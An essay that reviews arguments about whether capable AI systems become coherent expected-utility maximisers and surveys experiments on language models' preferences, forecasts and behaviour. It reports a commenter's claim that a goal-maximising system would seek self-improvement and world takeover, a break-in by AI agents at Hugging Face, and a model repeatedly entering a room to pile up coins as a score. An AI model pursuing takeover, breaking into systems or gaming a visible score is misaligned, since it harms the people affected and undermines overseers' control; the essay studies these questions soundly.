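Grace's argument assumes that an agent with conflicting preferences will want to reform them. In a footnote, she says it is not clear to her that the agent should, by its own standards.

Suppose an agent has $10 and is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. It buys an apple for $2 and sells it for $1, leaving it with $9. It considered both trades fair, so by its own comparisons $9 is as good as $10. If it instead buys at $1 and sells at $2, it ends up with $11, which by the same reasoning is no better than $10. Repeating such trades would show that almost any two amounts of money are equally good to the agent.

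We call the trade that left the agent with $9 a loss because the agent also prefers more money to less. But this preference conflicts with the two prices, and the axioms don't specify which of the three to give up. If the agent trusts both prices, it has no more reason to become more coherent than to become less coherent.

People who discover that they would buy an apple for $2 and sell it for $1 usually change one of the prices rather than stop wanting money, probably because many more of their plans depend on money than on the price of an apple. An AI system might do the same, depending on how it works. Thoma's answer, that an agent has a reason to become coherent if it wants to be settled in its choices, also depends on what the agent wants.

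Pressure from developers and users avoids this problem, because they judge a system by their own preferences. Assistant-Bot's user can see that $6 for evenings only is a worse deal than $5 for the ordinary membership, and can switch to a different assistant. But the same pressure can also fall on a coherent system if its preferences differ from theirs. In another of Grace's examples, you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball, and then your AI buys you one for $15 because it is Tuesday. The AI may be coherent, since it may value red balls more on Tuesdays. You would still want to change it, because the two of you together have wasted money.

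### What training on outcomes removes

In 2026, Yudkowsky returned to these outside pressures in a comment under *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. He thought Shah's objection had missed how the original argument worked. He argued that almost any training process that grades an AI system on later outcomes will penalise circular strategies, and that evolution does the same to animals, which is why they mostly behave as if they had ranked desires. A system could in principle have an infinitely strong preference for a history full of circular trades, but training would remove that preference.

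He cited a recent break-in by AI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In his view, agents with arbitrary preferences over histories would have been too incoherent to carry it out.

Another commenter replied that the case for danger must show first that the agent cares about outcomes, and then that a very competent agent which cares about outcomes will seek resources and resist interference. Shah objects only to skipping the first step. For example, an agent might want to avoid all planning and act at random, and satisfying that desire perfectly would not lead it to take over anything.

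The commenter agreed that training can supply the missing premise. Developers already reward systems for results, especially on tasks where a computer can check the answer. For this and other reasons, the commenter expects powerful AI systems to care almost exclusively about outcomes. But no theorem guarantees this, so alignment researchers might find a way to build powerful systems that don't. Another defence of Shah's post is that a definition can't establish the link between coherence and goal-directedness. If "coherent" means effective at bringing about future outcomes, then coherent agents are goal-directed only because goal-directedness is already part of the definition.

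How far training makes an AI system coherent may depend on how the system is scored. Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 points for each delivery and loses 1 for every step. The direct route takes four steps and earns 6 points. If the robot first goes round a three-step loop, it earns only 3, so training will tend to remove the loop. But if two routes both take four steps, they earn the same score, so training does not penalise a preference for one of them. If graders also deduct points for lying to the customer, training rewards preferences about how the robot makes the delivery as well as whether it does.

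So Yudkowsky is probably right that trained systems will seldom go round in wasteful circles. Training removes preferences about histories when they lower the score, but it can leave others in place and even create some. The Hugging Face attack fits this account. A break-in takes a series of steps directed at one result, so the twitching robot looks like a poor guide to real systems. But a single attack can't show whether the agents had one fixed ranking of outcomes that would also have guided them in other situations.

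### Bundles of habits

*Contra “Strong Coherence”* argues against expecting such a ranking. The post calls a system strongly coherent if its decisions are well described as maximising the expected value of a single fixed utility function over states of the world. Its author considers this unlikely and perhaps unnatural for intelligent systems, since we can't predict people or other animals very well by assuming that their final goals never change. The author presents this as low-confidence speculation and suggests studying trained game-playing agents to see how coherent they are.

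On the alternative view, a capable system is a collection of habits that different contexts activate. A coding assistant might run the tests after editing a file and apologise when a user is annoyed, without any ranking that compares their results. In *contra strong coherence*, a LessWrong discussion, one commenter finds the idea of a system that maximises a single goal perfectly sensible in theory. The commenter argues that for a system that knows a lot about the world and can run commands on a computer, some action maximises the expected number of paperclips, and that this action would typically involve self-improvement and taking over the world. The commenter adds that the question is whether people will build a system that looks for that action.

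A later LessWrong discussion questions whether making systems more capable also makes them more coherent. To become more capable, people earn money, take courses and befriend the powerful. To become more coherent, they might go on a long walk and think about what they have really wanted over the years. These activities compete for time, and someone who devotes their life to inner consistency may achieve nothing else. People and language models also learn a huge, disordered set of habits from others before they can examine any of them.

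One participant replied that the need for coherence comes from tasks rather than from minds. Suppose a company wants an AI system to manage a project for three months. The underlying model may have many conflicting habits, but the whole system, including its notes, tools and checks, has to keep working towards the same result or the project will fail. Developers want systems that can complete longer and longer tasks, so they will select the ones that do this. Bales's board of directors is the reverse case, in which three consistent people make up an inconsistent group.

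The original poster found this more plausible than the claim that a model's own habits will become consistent. The participant who proposed it went further and argued that habits with long-term aims will gradually gain control of the others, because only they plan for it. The poster answered that a model's training data and environment usually shape it much more than its existing habits do, and that the data and environment may reward short-term habits or penalise long-term ones.

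They also disagreed about present models. The poster thought models mostly try to carry out the instructions they are given, since they don't look for more tasks or persuade users to provide them. Another participant, who had tested OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, said following instructions could not fully explain their behaviour, because some of it reflected preferences about things beyond the current task.

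Part of this dispute arises because people use "coherence" for several different abilities. A system that runs a project well for three months may still make erratic mistakes (discussed in a later section) or be unable to keep a secret. One participant, who trains models to deny knowing certain facts, expects that questioners will still get those facts out of smarter models fairly easily. A system doesn't need that kind of consistency to manage a project, but it would need it to keep a goal hidden whenever anyone asked.

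## Whether language models' choices and forecasts are coherent

Researchers can test some of these predictions on language models. They can ask a model thousands of questions, each in a fresh session so that earlier answers don't affect later ones, and check whether a single ranking or a single set of probabilities fits the answers.

### Fitting a utility function to a model's answers

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) mainly asked models to choose between two outcomes, such as receiving a kayak and receiving a horse. They labelled the outcomes A and B and told the model to reply with the letter of the one it would prefer. In most experiments they asked each question ten times in each order, giving 20 answers per pair.

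The answers to a question often vary, so a fixed number for each outcome can't reproduce them. The researchers therefore assumed that each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) plus random noise with variance σ²(x), and that the model picks whichever outcome has the higher utility on that occasion. If the noise follows a normal distribution and is independent for each outcome, the probability of choosing x over y is

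P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z.

Suppose every variance is 1/2, so that the square root is 1, and a model picks the horse over the kayak in 14 of 20 answers and the kayak over $10 in 17 of 20. Since Φ(0.52) ≈ 0.70 and Φ(1.04) ≈ 0.85, we can put $10 at 0, the kayak at 1.04 and the horse at 1.56. The formula then predicts that the model will pick the horse over $10, a comparison we haven't used, with probability Φ(1.56) ≈ 0.94, or about 19 times in 20. If it does, one scale fits all three pairs. If it picks the horse only 8 times, no utilities fit well, because an outcome with a higher average utility must be picked more than half the time.

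Mazeika and colleagues used 500 outcomes, which form 124,750 pairs. They asked about only some of these pairs, concentrating on outcomes that had seldom come up and pairs whose estimated utilities were close. They then checked how well the fitted utilities predicted choices they had left out of the fitting.

### Coherence and capability

The study covered 18 models with downloadable weights and five proprietary ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Mazeika and colleagues compared each model's coherence with its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. More capable models gave more decisive answers, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices better. They also had fewer preference cycles among three outcomes, with the rate below 1 per cent for the largest models.

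The researchers also compared the utility they fitted to each lottery, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, with the lottery's expected utility. The gap between the two was smaller in more capable models. This was also true when the model had to supply the probabilities itself, as when it compared a Democratic victory in the 2028 presidential election with victories by particular candidates.

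Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems had emerged in these models and that some of them were disturbing. They fitted curves showing how utility rose with the number of lives saved in each country, and calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The next section discusses whether such numbers predict what a model does.

One of their results fits poorly with the idea of a stable maximiser. When GPT-4o chose between $1,000 now and a different sum up to five years later, its choices closely followed a hyperbolic curve. An agent that discounts this way can reverse its choices as a date approaches. But the experiment varied only the delay from the present, so it didn't show whether GPT-4o would reverse its choices.

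In measuring coherence, Mazeika and colleagues treated decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes has complete preferences and would look as indecisive as possible. Their test for cycles was also easy. Cycles are most likely among outcomes of similar value, and many of their pairs differed greatly in value because the outcomes ranged from receiving $10 to an asteroid devastating the Earth.

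When the models had no clear preference between two outcomes, GPT-4o tended to answer A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer B, whichever outcome had that letter. Averaging over both orders of the outcomes turns such answers into an even split. This made the utilities fit much better, so the researchers concluded that models use a fixed letter to express indifference. But averaging would also improve the fit if a bias towards one letter were masking a weak preference.

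### Choices that depend on the menu

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, looked at the probabilities behind the answers. A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It gives every possible token i a score uᵢ, known as a logit, and picks token i with probability

P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(uⱼ/τ)

where the sum runs over all tokens and τ, the temperature, controls how random the choice is. Buchanan and Foster treated the scores of the answer letters as utilities. They could read these scores directly in seven models with downloadable weights. For five proprietary models, they mostly estimated the probabilities from repeated answers.

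Each question offered portfolios with a stated expected return and standard deviation. The models had to answer at once with a single letter, and Buchanan and Foster ran six tests, each scored from 0 to 1:

| Test | What a perfect score requires | Scores of the 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Answering only with letters from the menu | 0.758 to 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Treating two identical portfolios alike | 0.000 to 0.836 |
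| Monotonicity | Favouring a higher return with less risk | 1.000 |
| Continuity | Passing through indifference as a portfolio gradually improves | 1.000 |
| Transitivity | Ranking three portfolios without a cycle | 0.857 to 1.000 |
| Irrelevant alternatives | Keeping the same odds between two portfolios when a worse third one is added | 0.122 to 0.920 |

The models handled the content of the portfolios well, but their choices were sensitive to how the menu presented them. Several almost always chose the same letter when the two portfolios were identical. This is harmless when the portfolios are identical, but the same habit can determine the choice when they are nearly equal. Buchanan and Foster therefore asked most questions in both orders and removed the effect of position before running the other tests.

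The last test is unrelated to the independence axiom, despite the similar name. Gemma 4 had the lowest average score, 0.122, which means the odds changed by a factor of about 15. With a change that large, adding a portfolio worse than both existing ones could raise the probability of choosing one of those two over the other from 60 to 96 per cent. Maurice had a reason to care what else was on offer, but the addition of a worse portfolio is no reason to choose differently between the original two.

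However, this score penalises decisive models more. Llama 3.1 8B scored highest, but its logits responded only about a fortieth as strongly to a portfolio's value as Gemma 4's did, so a similar disturbance in value would hardly change its odds of choosing one portfolio over another. Buchanan and Foster found that adding an option mostly changed how strongly a model favoured a portfolio and seldom which one it favoured.

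They went on to estimate each model's attitude to risk with the function

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return, σ the standard deviation, and β the penalty for risk. Every model was risk-averse, with β between about 0.003 and 0.011. Take a portfolio that returns 5 per cent with a standard deviation of 10, and another that returns 9 per cent with a standard deviation of 30. The safer one is better if β is above 4/856 ≈ 0.0047. Qwen 3 8B, at 0.003, should therefore take the riskier portfolio, and Ministral 3 8B, at 0.011, the safer one.

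Developers can also train a model towards a chosen β. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B towards β values of 0.0001 and 0.0045, and on new menus they measured 0.000087 and 0.00456. Both versions treated identical portfolios almost equally, scoring about 0.99 on reflexivity. A model's coherence in a narrow domain may therefore depend heavily on whether developers trained it for that domain.

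### One noisy ranking or several

Mazeika and colleagues' formula treats inconsistent answers as noise around one ranking. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested this assumption on seven models with downloadable weights. The models compared 50 jokes by how funny they were, 50 US cities by population and 50 isotopes by half-life. They also chose which of two people, from a list of 50, a runaway car should kill. The researchers asked about every pair in both orders and with four wordings.

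If a model's answers come from a single ranking plus independent, identically distributed noise, they must satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. This means that if the model chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it must choose A over C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. Chawla and colleagues found that, in nearly every combination of model and task, the answers fell short of this by more than the amount they estimated chance alone would produce. Holding the wording and order fixed did not remove the shortfall.

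The test does not rule out every kind of noise around a single ranking. Mazeika and colleagues allowed each outcome its own variance, and unequal variances can violate strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with a variance of 9 for A and 1/2 for the others. B beats C 84 per cent of the time, so strong stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least that often, but A does so only 74 per cent of the time.

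However, unequal variances can't produce a cycle in which each option wins most of its comparisons against the next, and Chawla and colleagues give an example of such a cycle. The model GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

They suggest that a model contains several consistent rankings and draws on a different one each time. Bales's example of a board of directors shows how this could create a cycle. If a model answered each question by consulting Alice, Bob or Carol at random, it would choose X over Y two thirds of the time, and would choose Y over Z and Z over X equally often, even though every director's ranking is consistent.

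Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture of up to five rankings to the answers and tested it on held-out pairs. The mixture predicted the answers at least as well as a single ranking in most cases, and improved most on half-lives and the car dilemmas. On the dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B.

A model whose answers fit several rankings doesn't necessarily have several sets of values. City populations have a correct order, but DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers suggested two rankings that put Denver third and a more heavily weighted one that put it 41st. The difference seems to reflect confusion about Denver. A mixture of rankings also doesn't explain every inconsistency. Gemma 4 31B violated strong stochastic transitivity on the dilemmas more than chance would predict, yet the fitted mixture gave it only one ranking. Chawla and colleagues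 acknowledge that noise correlated across items could look like several rankings, and that they have no independent evidence that the rankings exist inside the models.

### Moral choices

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, reached a different conclusion about mixtures. They gave five models pairs of short stories about moral violations and asked which was worse. The stories covered seven principles, including loyalty, fairness and physical care, at six levels of severity. With both orders of presentation, this made 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all. The researchers read the probability of each answer from the first token and compared the probabilities with three standards:

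- In 36 sets, one ranking of the principles agreed with the more likely answer for every pair.
- In 8 sets, one ranking had a probability of at least 90 per cent for every pair.
- In 13 sets, some mixture of consistent rankings could have produced the probabilities.

A mixture fits fewer sets than a single ranking does because the first standard is very loose. The ranking only has to agree with the majority choice in each pair. Suppose a model chooses x over y 90 per cent of the time, y over z 90 per cent of the time, and x over z 60 per cent of the time. The ranking x, y, z agrees with every majority, so the model meets the first standard. In a mixture that matched the first two figures, at most 10 per cent of the rankings could put y above x, and at most 10 per cent could put z above y. At least 80 per cent would then have to put x above z, but the model chooses x over z only 60 per cent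 of the time, so no mixture fits. In the example of Alice, Bob and Carol, a mixture fits and a single ranking does not.

This also explains how the two studies can both be right. Any probabilities that Chawla and colleagues' mixture can generate would meet the third standard. Wasson and colleagues asked whether any mixture fits the data. Chawla and colleagues showed that their mixture usually predicts at least as well as a single ranking, and a mixture can predict better than a single ranking without fitting the data.

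The order of the stories had a large effect here too. Reversing it changed the ranking or the pattern of violations in 26 of 30 comparisons between the two orders. In one of Grok's sets, physical care moved from the most serious principle to the second least serious.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 sets, these problems largely disappeared. Four of the five models then had a consistent ranking, with physical care first and loyalty last. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, this average ranking did not match the ranking from any single set. The researchers call the average ranking an artefact, which may be too strong, since an average can describe a real tendency. But a user asks one question in one order, and the average is a poor guide to the answer they will get. Utilities that researchers fit after averaging over both orders have the same limitation.

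### Two ways to ask about the same price

Companies may also use language models to judge what a customer would prefer. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested such judgements for flights, apartments and hotels. They described a customer's tastes to six models and asked for the most the customer would pay for an item, in dollars, and how many dollars the price of one offer would have to change by to make it exactly as good as another.

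A model's estimates of how much a customer would pay for two options should agree with its estimate of the price change that would make the customer indifferent between them. Suppose a model estimates that a customer would pay up to $400 for flight A, which costs $300, and up to $500 for flight B, which costs $360. Flight B then offers a surplus of $140 and flight A only $100, so B's price could rise by $40 before the customer stopped preferring it. If the model instead estimates that B would have to become $20 cheaper to be as attractive as A, a booking system would choose B using the first two estimates and A using the third.

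Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times and tested whether any set of dollar values for the items could fit the average answers. For five of the models, no set fitted in any of the nine combinations of product and customer, and for Qwen 3.6 27B, none fitted in four of the nine. With the best-fitting values, each model's typical error was 2 to 6 per cent of the price for flights and apartments, and 19 to 45 per cent for hotels. The preferred offer clearly differed between the two methods in 1 to 6 of the 48 comparisons, depending on the model.

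Counting failed tests can mislead. Qwen had the largest error for hotels but failed the fewest tests, probably because its answers varied so much that the researchers could not rule out chance. The test also assumes that an offer's value is the item's value minus its price. A customer on a tight budget might violate that assumption without being inconsistent.

### Betting against a model's forecasts

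An agent also needs consistent probabilities to maximise expected utility. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures how inconsistent a model's forecast probabilities are by the profit a bettor could guarantee by trading at those probabilities.

They gave 15 models the last 60 daily returns of a stock and asked about its return on the next trading day. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, measured in standard deviations of recent returns. These ranges can be combined into 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain, so they asked 14 questions, each in a separate session. They repeated this for 100 stock-days (two stocks on each of 50 dates).

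In one example, a model gave these probabilities:

| Range of the return | Stated probability |
|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | 0.4000 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.3833 |
| −1 to 1 | 0.8167 |

The first two should add up to the third, but their sum is only 0.7833. A bettor can therefore buy a third of a unit on each narrow range, which costs 0.2611, and sell a third of a unit on the wide range for 0.2722. If the return falls between −1 and 1, one of the purchased bets pays what the bettor owes on the wide one. Otherwise, no bet pays. The bettor keeps about 0.011 in either case.

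To find the largest guaranteed profit from all 14 forecasts, Andrews and Sarkar used a computer to solve

profit = max over b of min over ω of Σ bᵢ(Mᵢ(ω) − pᵢ), with Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1

Here pᵢ is the forecast for event i, bᵢ is the stake on it (negative for a bet against), and Mᵢ(ω) is 1 if the event happens in outcome ω and 0 otherwise. The profit is zero exactly when the forecasts obey the laws of probability. It also equals the smallest number d such that changing each forecast by at most d can make them obey those laws. In the example, moving each of the three probabilities by 0.011 is enough.

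Average profit ranged from 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Randomness was not the main cause of the incoherence. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer on all five attempts 95 per cent of the time, so averaging its answers helped only a little. Details that should make no difference had a larger effect. Remarks such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way" increased its incoherence, and a note that the user's gut feeling was about 70 per cent had one of the largest effects. Questions about two stocks or several days at once also produced more inconsistency. But when Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in one prompt, the profit fell almost to zero.

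That last result suggests that the model can make its forecasts coherent when they appear together. But a bettor who asks each question separately can still exploit it. Andrews and Sarkar used the profit only as a measure, and nobody traded with the models.

Coherent forecasts need not be accurate. A forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150 per cent tomorrow is coherent. Across the 15 models, however, the more coherent models also tended to be more accurate. Andrews and Sarkar measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. The rank correlation between profit and Brier score was 0.91, although the Brier scores varied only from 0.197 to 0.216. Some models' training data may have included the dates in question, which could have affected their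 accuracy.

Part of this connection is mathematical, because moving incoherent forecasts to the nearest coherent ones reduces the total squared error whatever happens. In the example, it falls by 3 × 0.0111² ≈ 0.0004. For Mistral Small 3.2, the same correction is guaranteed to reduce the error by an average of at least 0.003 per question, a noticeable part of the 0.019 gap between the best and worst models. The rest of the correlation presumably arises because better forecasters are better at several things.

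### Training a model against the bettor

In an earlier paper, Andrews proposed using such profits in training. Dragonevskiy (2026) tried this on small models in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* and gave a reason why learning to predict text may not be enough.

Suppose people who affirm a claim write 70 per cent of formal texts and 30 per cent of informal ones, and people who deny it write the rest. A perfect predictor of text will give the claim a probability of 0.7 after a formal question and 0.3 after an informal one. A bettor can sell the predictor a bet on the claim at 0.7 and buy it back at 0.3, gaining 0.4 whether or not the claim is true. More data won't remove the inconsistency, because both probabilities correctly predict what the texts contain.

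Dragonevskiy therefore penalised the model Qwen2.5-1.5B for the profit a bettor could make from its inconsistent answers about a statement and its negation, or about the same question in two formats. In the first experiment, two of four training runs went wrong because a model can be coherent in useless ways, such as giving every statement a probability of 0.5 or giving extreme but matching answers that ignore the truth.

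The second experiment added a penalty for errors on known facts. Over ten runs, the median inconsistency between statements and their negations was 0.0015, compared with 0.28 after training only on the task. The average profit across formats fell from 0.12 to 0.04, and accuracy on new facts was 85 per cent instead of 83. In a further test, the penalty for factual errors accounted for some of the improvement on negations but none of the improvement across formats.

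The method was less stable on a seven-billion-parameter model, where one of four runs collapsed on factual questions. Before training, that model's forecasts had seemed almost perfectly coherent within a single format, but it was close to certain about nearly everything. A model that gives every statement a probability near 0 or 1 can easily avoid contradicting itself, so a low betting profit is informative only alongside a measure of whether the model's confidence is justified.

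### What forced choice hides

Most of the studies of choice required the model to pick one of two options, which makes it very hard to tell a preferential gap from indifference. Buchanan and Foster's completeness test doesn't help distinguish them, because it checks only that the model answers with a letter from the menu.

A utility function can also fit an agent's choices well even if the agent's preferences have gaps. For example, the Fabergé egg could have an average utility of 0 and the egg plus a dollar 0.3, each with a variance of 0.01, while the wedding album has an average of 0.15 and a variance of 9. Mazeika and colleagues' formula then predicts that the egg plus a dollar will beat the plain egg 98 per cent of the time, while each will beat the album about half the time. An agent with a gap would choose this way, but the formula represents the gap as noise in the album's value. Repeating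 the question with slightly improved options would reveal the pattern, but researchers would have to look for it rather than treating it as variance.

The answers that researchers discard may be some evidence of gaps in models' preferences. Chawla and colleagues report that models often refuse to choose in difficult ethical cases, but discarded replies that did not name one of the two options. In Buchanan and Foster's study, Llama 3.1 70B put about a quarter of its probability on tokens that were not among the options offered. Some of those tokens may have been formatting marks, so a refusal would be better evidence.

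How far apart the options are also affects how coherent a model looks. Mazeika and colleagues found few cycles in a list that mixed trivial outcomes with catastrophic ones, and Buchanan and Foster found few among portfolios that differ in only two numbers. Chawla and colleagues compared jokes with jokes and cities with cities, so more of their pairs were probably close. Reasoning before answering may also matter. Buchanan and Foster, like Wasson and colleagues, recorded answers that models gave without reasoning, and models that reason first sometimes reach different conclusions. Reasoning does not guarantee consistency, though, since DeepSeek-R1 14B reasoned first and still needed several rankings.

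The third step of the coherence argument predicts that advanced systems will maximise expected utility. Mazeika and colleagues' results fit that prediction best, because their measures of coherence improved with capability. The later studies make it harder to conclude that the trend leads to a single utility function. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 are far more capable than any model in the 2025 study, yet both failed all nine of Ford and colleagues' tests. Those tests concerned a customer's preferences, so a model could fail them and still have consistent preferences of its own.

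## Whether a model's measured preferences predict its behaviour

GPT-4o's answers to questions from Mazeika and colleagues suggested that it values Japanese lives above American ones. If it does, it should also act differently depending on whether its work could save Japanese or American lives. But a utility function can predict a model's answers to further questions of the same kind very well without predicting anything else the model does.

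### Working for a preferred outcome

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models write better when good work would bring about something they prefer. They used seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini, and four kinds of outcome. Three involved saving the lives of people of a given religion, people of a given nationality, or animals of a given species. The fourth was political policies.

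They first fitted utilities to each model's choices, using Mazeika and colleagues' method. This produced 28 rankings, one for each pairing of a model with a kind of outcome. On average, the rankings predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting, and even the worst predicted 88.9 per cent.

The models then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts and technical incident reports, and translated Chinese into English. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The prompts came in 8,400 pairs. Within each pair, only the outcome differed, coming from the top third of the model's own ranking in one prompt and the bottom third in the other. Three language models judged which entry was better, without knowing what the sponsor had offered.

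Entries written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 48.7 to 53.6. Zhou and Ackerman ran other comparisons to check that the models could vary the quality of their work and that the judges would notice:

| First prompt | Second prompt | How often the first prompt's entry won |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | Less preferred outcome | 51.2% |
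| Appeal to make a strong effort | No appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator | "Skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The appeal for effort reliably improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, while the preferred outcome did so in none. The appeal also made incident reports about 66 words longer, while the preferred outcome added less than two words.

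An expected utility maximiser might also have treated the two prizes alike. Suppose extra effort raises its chance of winning by 5 percentage points. This adds 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 to its expected utility for a prize with a utility of 10, and 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 for a prize with a utility of 2. If the maximiser counts the effort as a loss of 0.3, it will work hard only for the first prize. If it counts the effort as no loss, it will do its best for both, and the judges will see no difference.

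The models' essays improved when someone appealed for more effort, so the models had not already been doing their best. Essays written for a preferred outcome did no better than those written for the ordinary prompt without the appeal, winning 48.6 per cent of the time. Larger gaps in utility made no difference, and neither did letting the models reason before writing.

The models may not have believed that a sponsor would save anyone. They did respond to the offers, since harmful outcomes lowered the quality of their work. But developers train models not to help with harmful causes, and that training could affect a model's writing whether or not it believes the offer. Zhou and Ackerman's conclusion that the preferences "affirmatively do not serve as behavioral incentives" is too strong, because their experiment tested only one kind of incentive and one kind of behaviour and did not include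 the most capable models.

They also cite a study by Katarina Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks. A model that ranks some nationalities above others could therefore do harm if someone asked it how to distribute aid, even if it would never work harder to save the people it ranks highest.

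### Choosing what to read

Stated preferences predicted behaviour better in an experiment where the behaviour was closer to the original question. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) asked three Claude models what they would like to talk about, using three wordings 100 times each. When asked what they would *most* like to discuss, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 often named consciousness and understanding. Sonnet 3.7's interests were less settled.

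Each model then explored a virtual environment with four rooms, each containing 20 letters. One room had letters on topics the model had said it liked, and the other three had coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model. After a short tour, the model could move between rooms and read letters, which it answered automatically. Left to explore freely, Opus 4 read an average of 4.6 letters on its favourite topics per session and about two from each of the other rooms. Sonnet 4 read 9.8 on its favourite topics and two or three from each of the others. Only 26 per cent of the letters Sonnet 3.7 read were on its favourite topics, about what one would expect by chance.

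Tagliabue and Dung then added coins. In one condition, the model had 200 coins and had to pay 20 to enter the room with its favourite topics, but only 2 to enter the room with criticism. In another, it earned 2 coins for entering the favourite room and 20 for entering the criticism room. Each model had ten sessions in each condition, with these average numbers of letters read:

| Model | Favourite topics (cost 20) | Criticism (cost 2) | Favourite topics (earned 2) | Criticism (earned 20) |
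|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Sonnet 4 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| Sonnet 3.7 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 5.8 |

Opus 4 kept to its favourite topics in both conditions, but only narrowly when criticism paid more. The cost was lower than it looks, because a model could pay once and then stay to read all 20 letters. Sonnet 4 did not understand this, and Opus 4 sometimes acted as if it had run out of coins when it had plenty left.

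The two Sonnet models moved to the criticism room when it paid more coins. This is consistent with their stated interests, since an agent can like philosophy but like coins more. The coins had no stated use, yet Sonnet 3.7 kept walking in and out of the criticism room after it had stopped reading letters, and collected an average of 1,150 coins in ten minutes. It may have valued coins, or it may treat any visible score as something to increase. In one session, Opus 4 decided that it should resist collecting coins and spent most of the remaining time in the hallway.

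Measured preferences can also fail to predict behaviour when the outcome depends on what someone else does. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares one-off choices, of the kind psychologists use to measure how much people care about others, with choices in strategic games. The preferences inferred from the one-off choices gave more weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment than those inferred from the games. Predictions based on the one-off choices would therefore overstate how considerate the models are in games.

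### Preferences about time

The same problem arises with choices between money now and money later. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave small Qwen3 models a standard questionnaire with 27 such choices. The score, k, assumes hyperbolic discounting, which divides each amount by 1 + k × days of delay, so a higher k means more impatience. The models scored below 0.005, compared with about 0.013 for a typical group of people. At k = 0.005, $85 in a week is worth 85/1.035 ≈ $82 today, so a model with that score should prefer it to $31 today.

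Yet when Qwen3-4B wrote out its reasoning first, it took the $31, mentioning possible inflation and missed opportunities. It still took the $31 when the researchers had raised the later sum to $620, a choice that no ordinary rate of inflation could justify. An agent using the formula would need a k of more than (620/31 − 1)/7 ≈ 2.7 to make that choice, over 500 times the highest score on the questionnaire. Qwen3-8B, playing a person with a heroin addiction, once chose to wait 117 days for the same sum it could have had immediately, and described this as impulse control.

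In these cases the written reasoning does not support the choice that follows it. Rios-Sialer and colleagues think the reasoning justified choices the model would have made anyway. The examples are extreme and come from small models, but they show why a sensible-sounding explanation is weak evidence of a stable preference. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) also found that most of the models it tested did not fit standard discounting, under which an agent should become more willing to wait as the reward grows and less willing as the delay grows.

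Rios-Sialer and colleagues then tested 30 models on a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum, from $100,000 to $500,000, in ten years. Some prompts gave a deadline. If it was one, two or five years away, only the $20,000 could arrive in time, so there was a correct answer. Other prompts gave no deadline, leaving the model to decide how much it cared about waiting. Three of the models show how differently these two tests can turn out:

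| Model | Correct choice with a deadline of 1–5 years | Chose larger sum, no deadline, larger sum listed first | Chose larger sum, no deadline, larger sum listed second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 50% | 100% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 17% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 92% | 96% |

Qwen steadily preferred the larger sum, but when there was a deadline it ignored it and almost always took whichever option came first. Sonnet 4.6 handled the deadline perfectly, but without one it mostly chose whichever option came second. Averaged over both orders, it then chose the larger sum 55 per cent of the time, which looks like near indifference and hides the effect of position. A model can therefore be very good at pursuing an aim given in the prompt without having a settled preference of its own when the prompt gives none.

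The researchers suspect that the Claude models passed the deadline test with a crude rule, choosing the smaller sum for any deadline under ten years. This rule is hard to tell apart from good reasoning because the larger sum arrives in ten years, so the correct answer changes at exactly that point.

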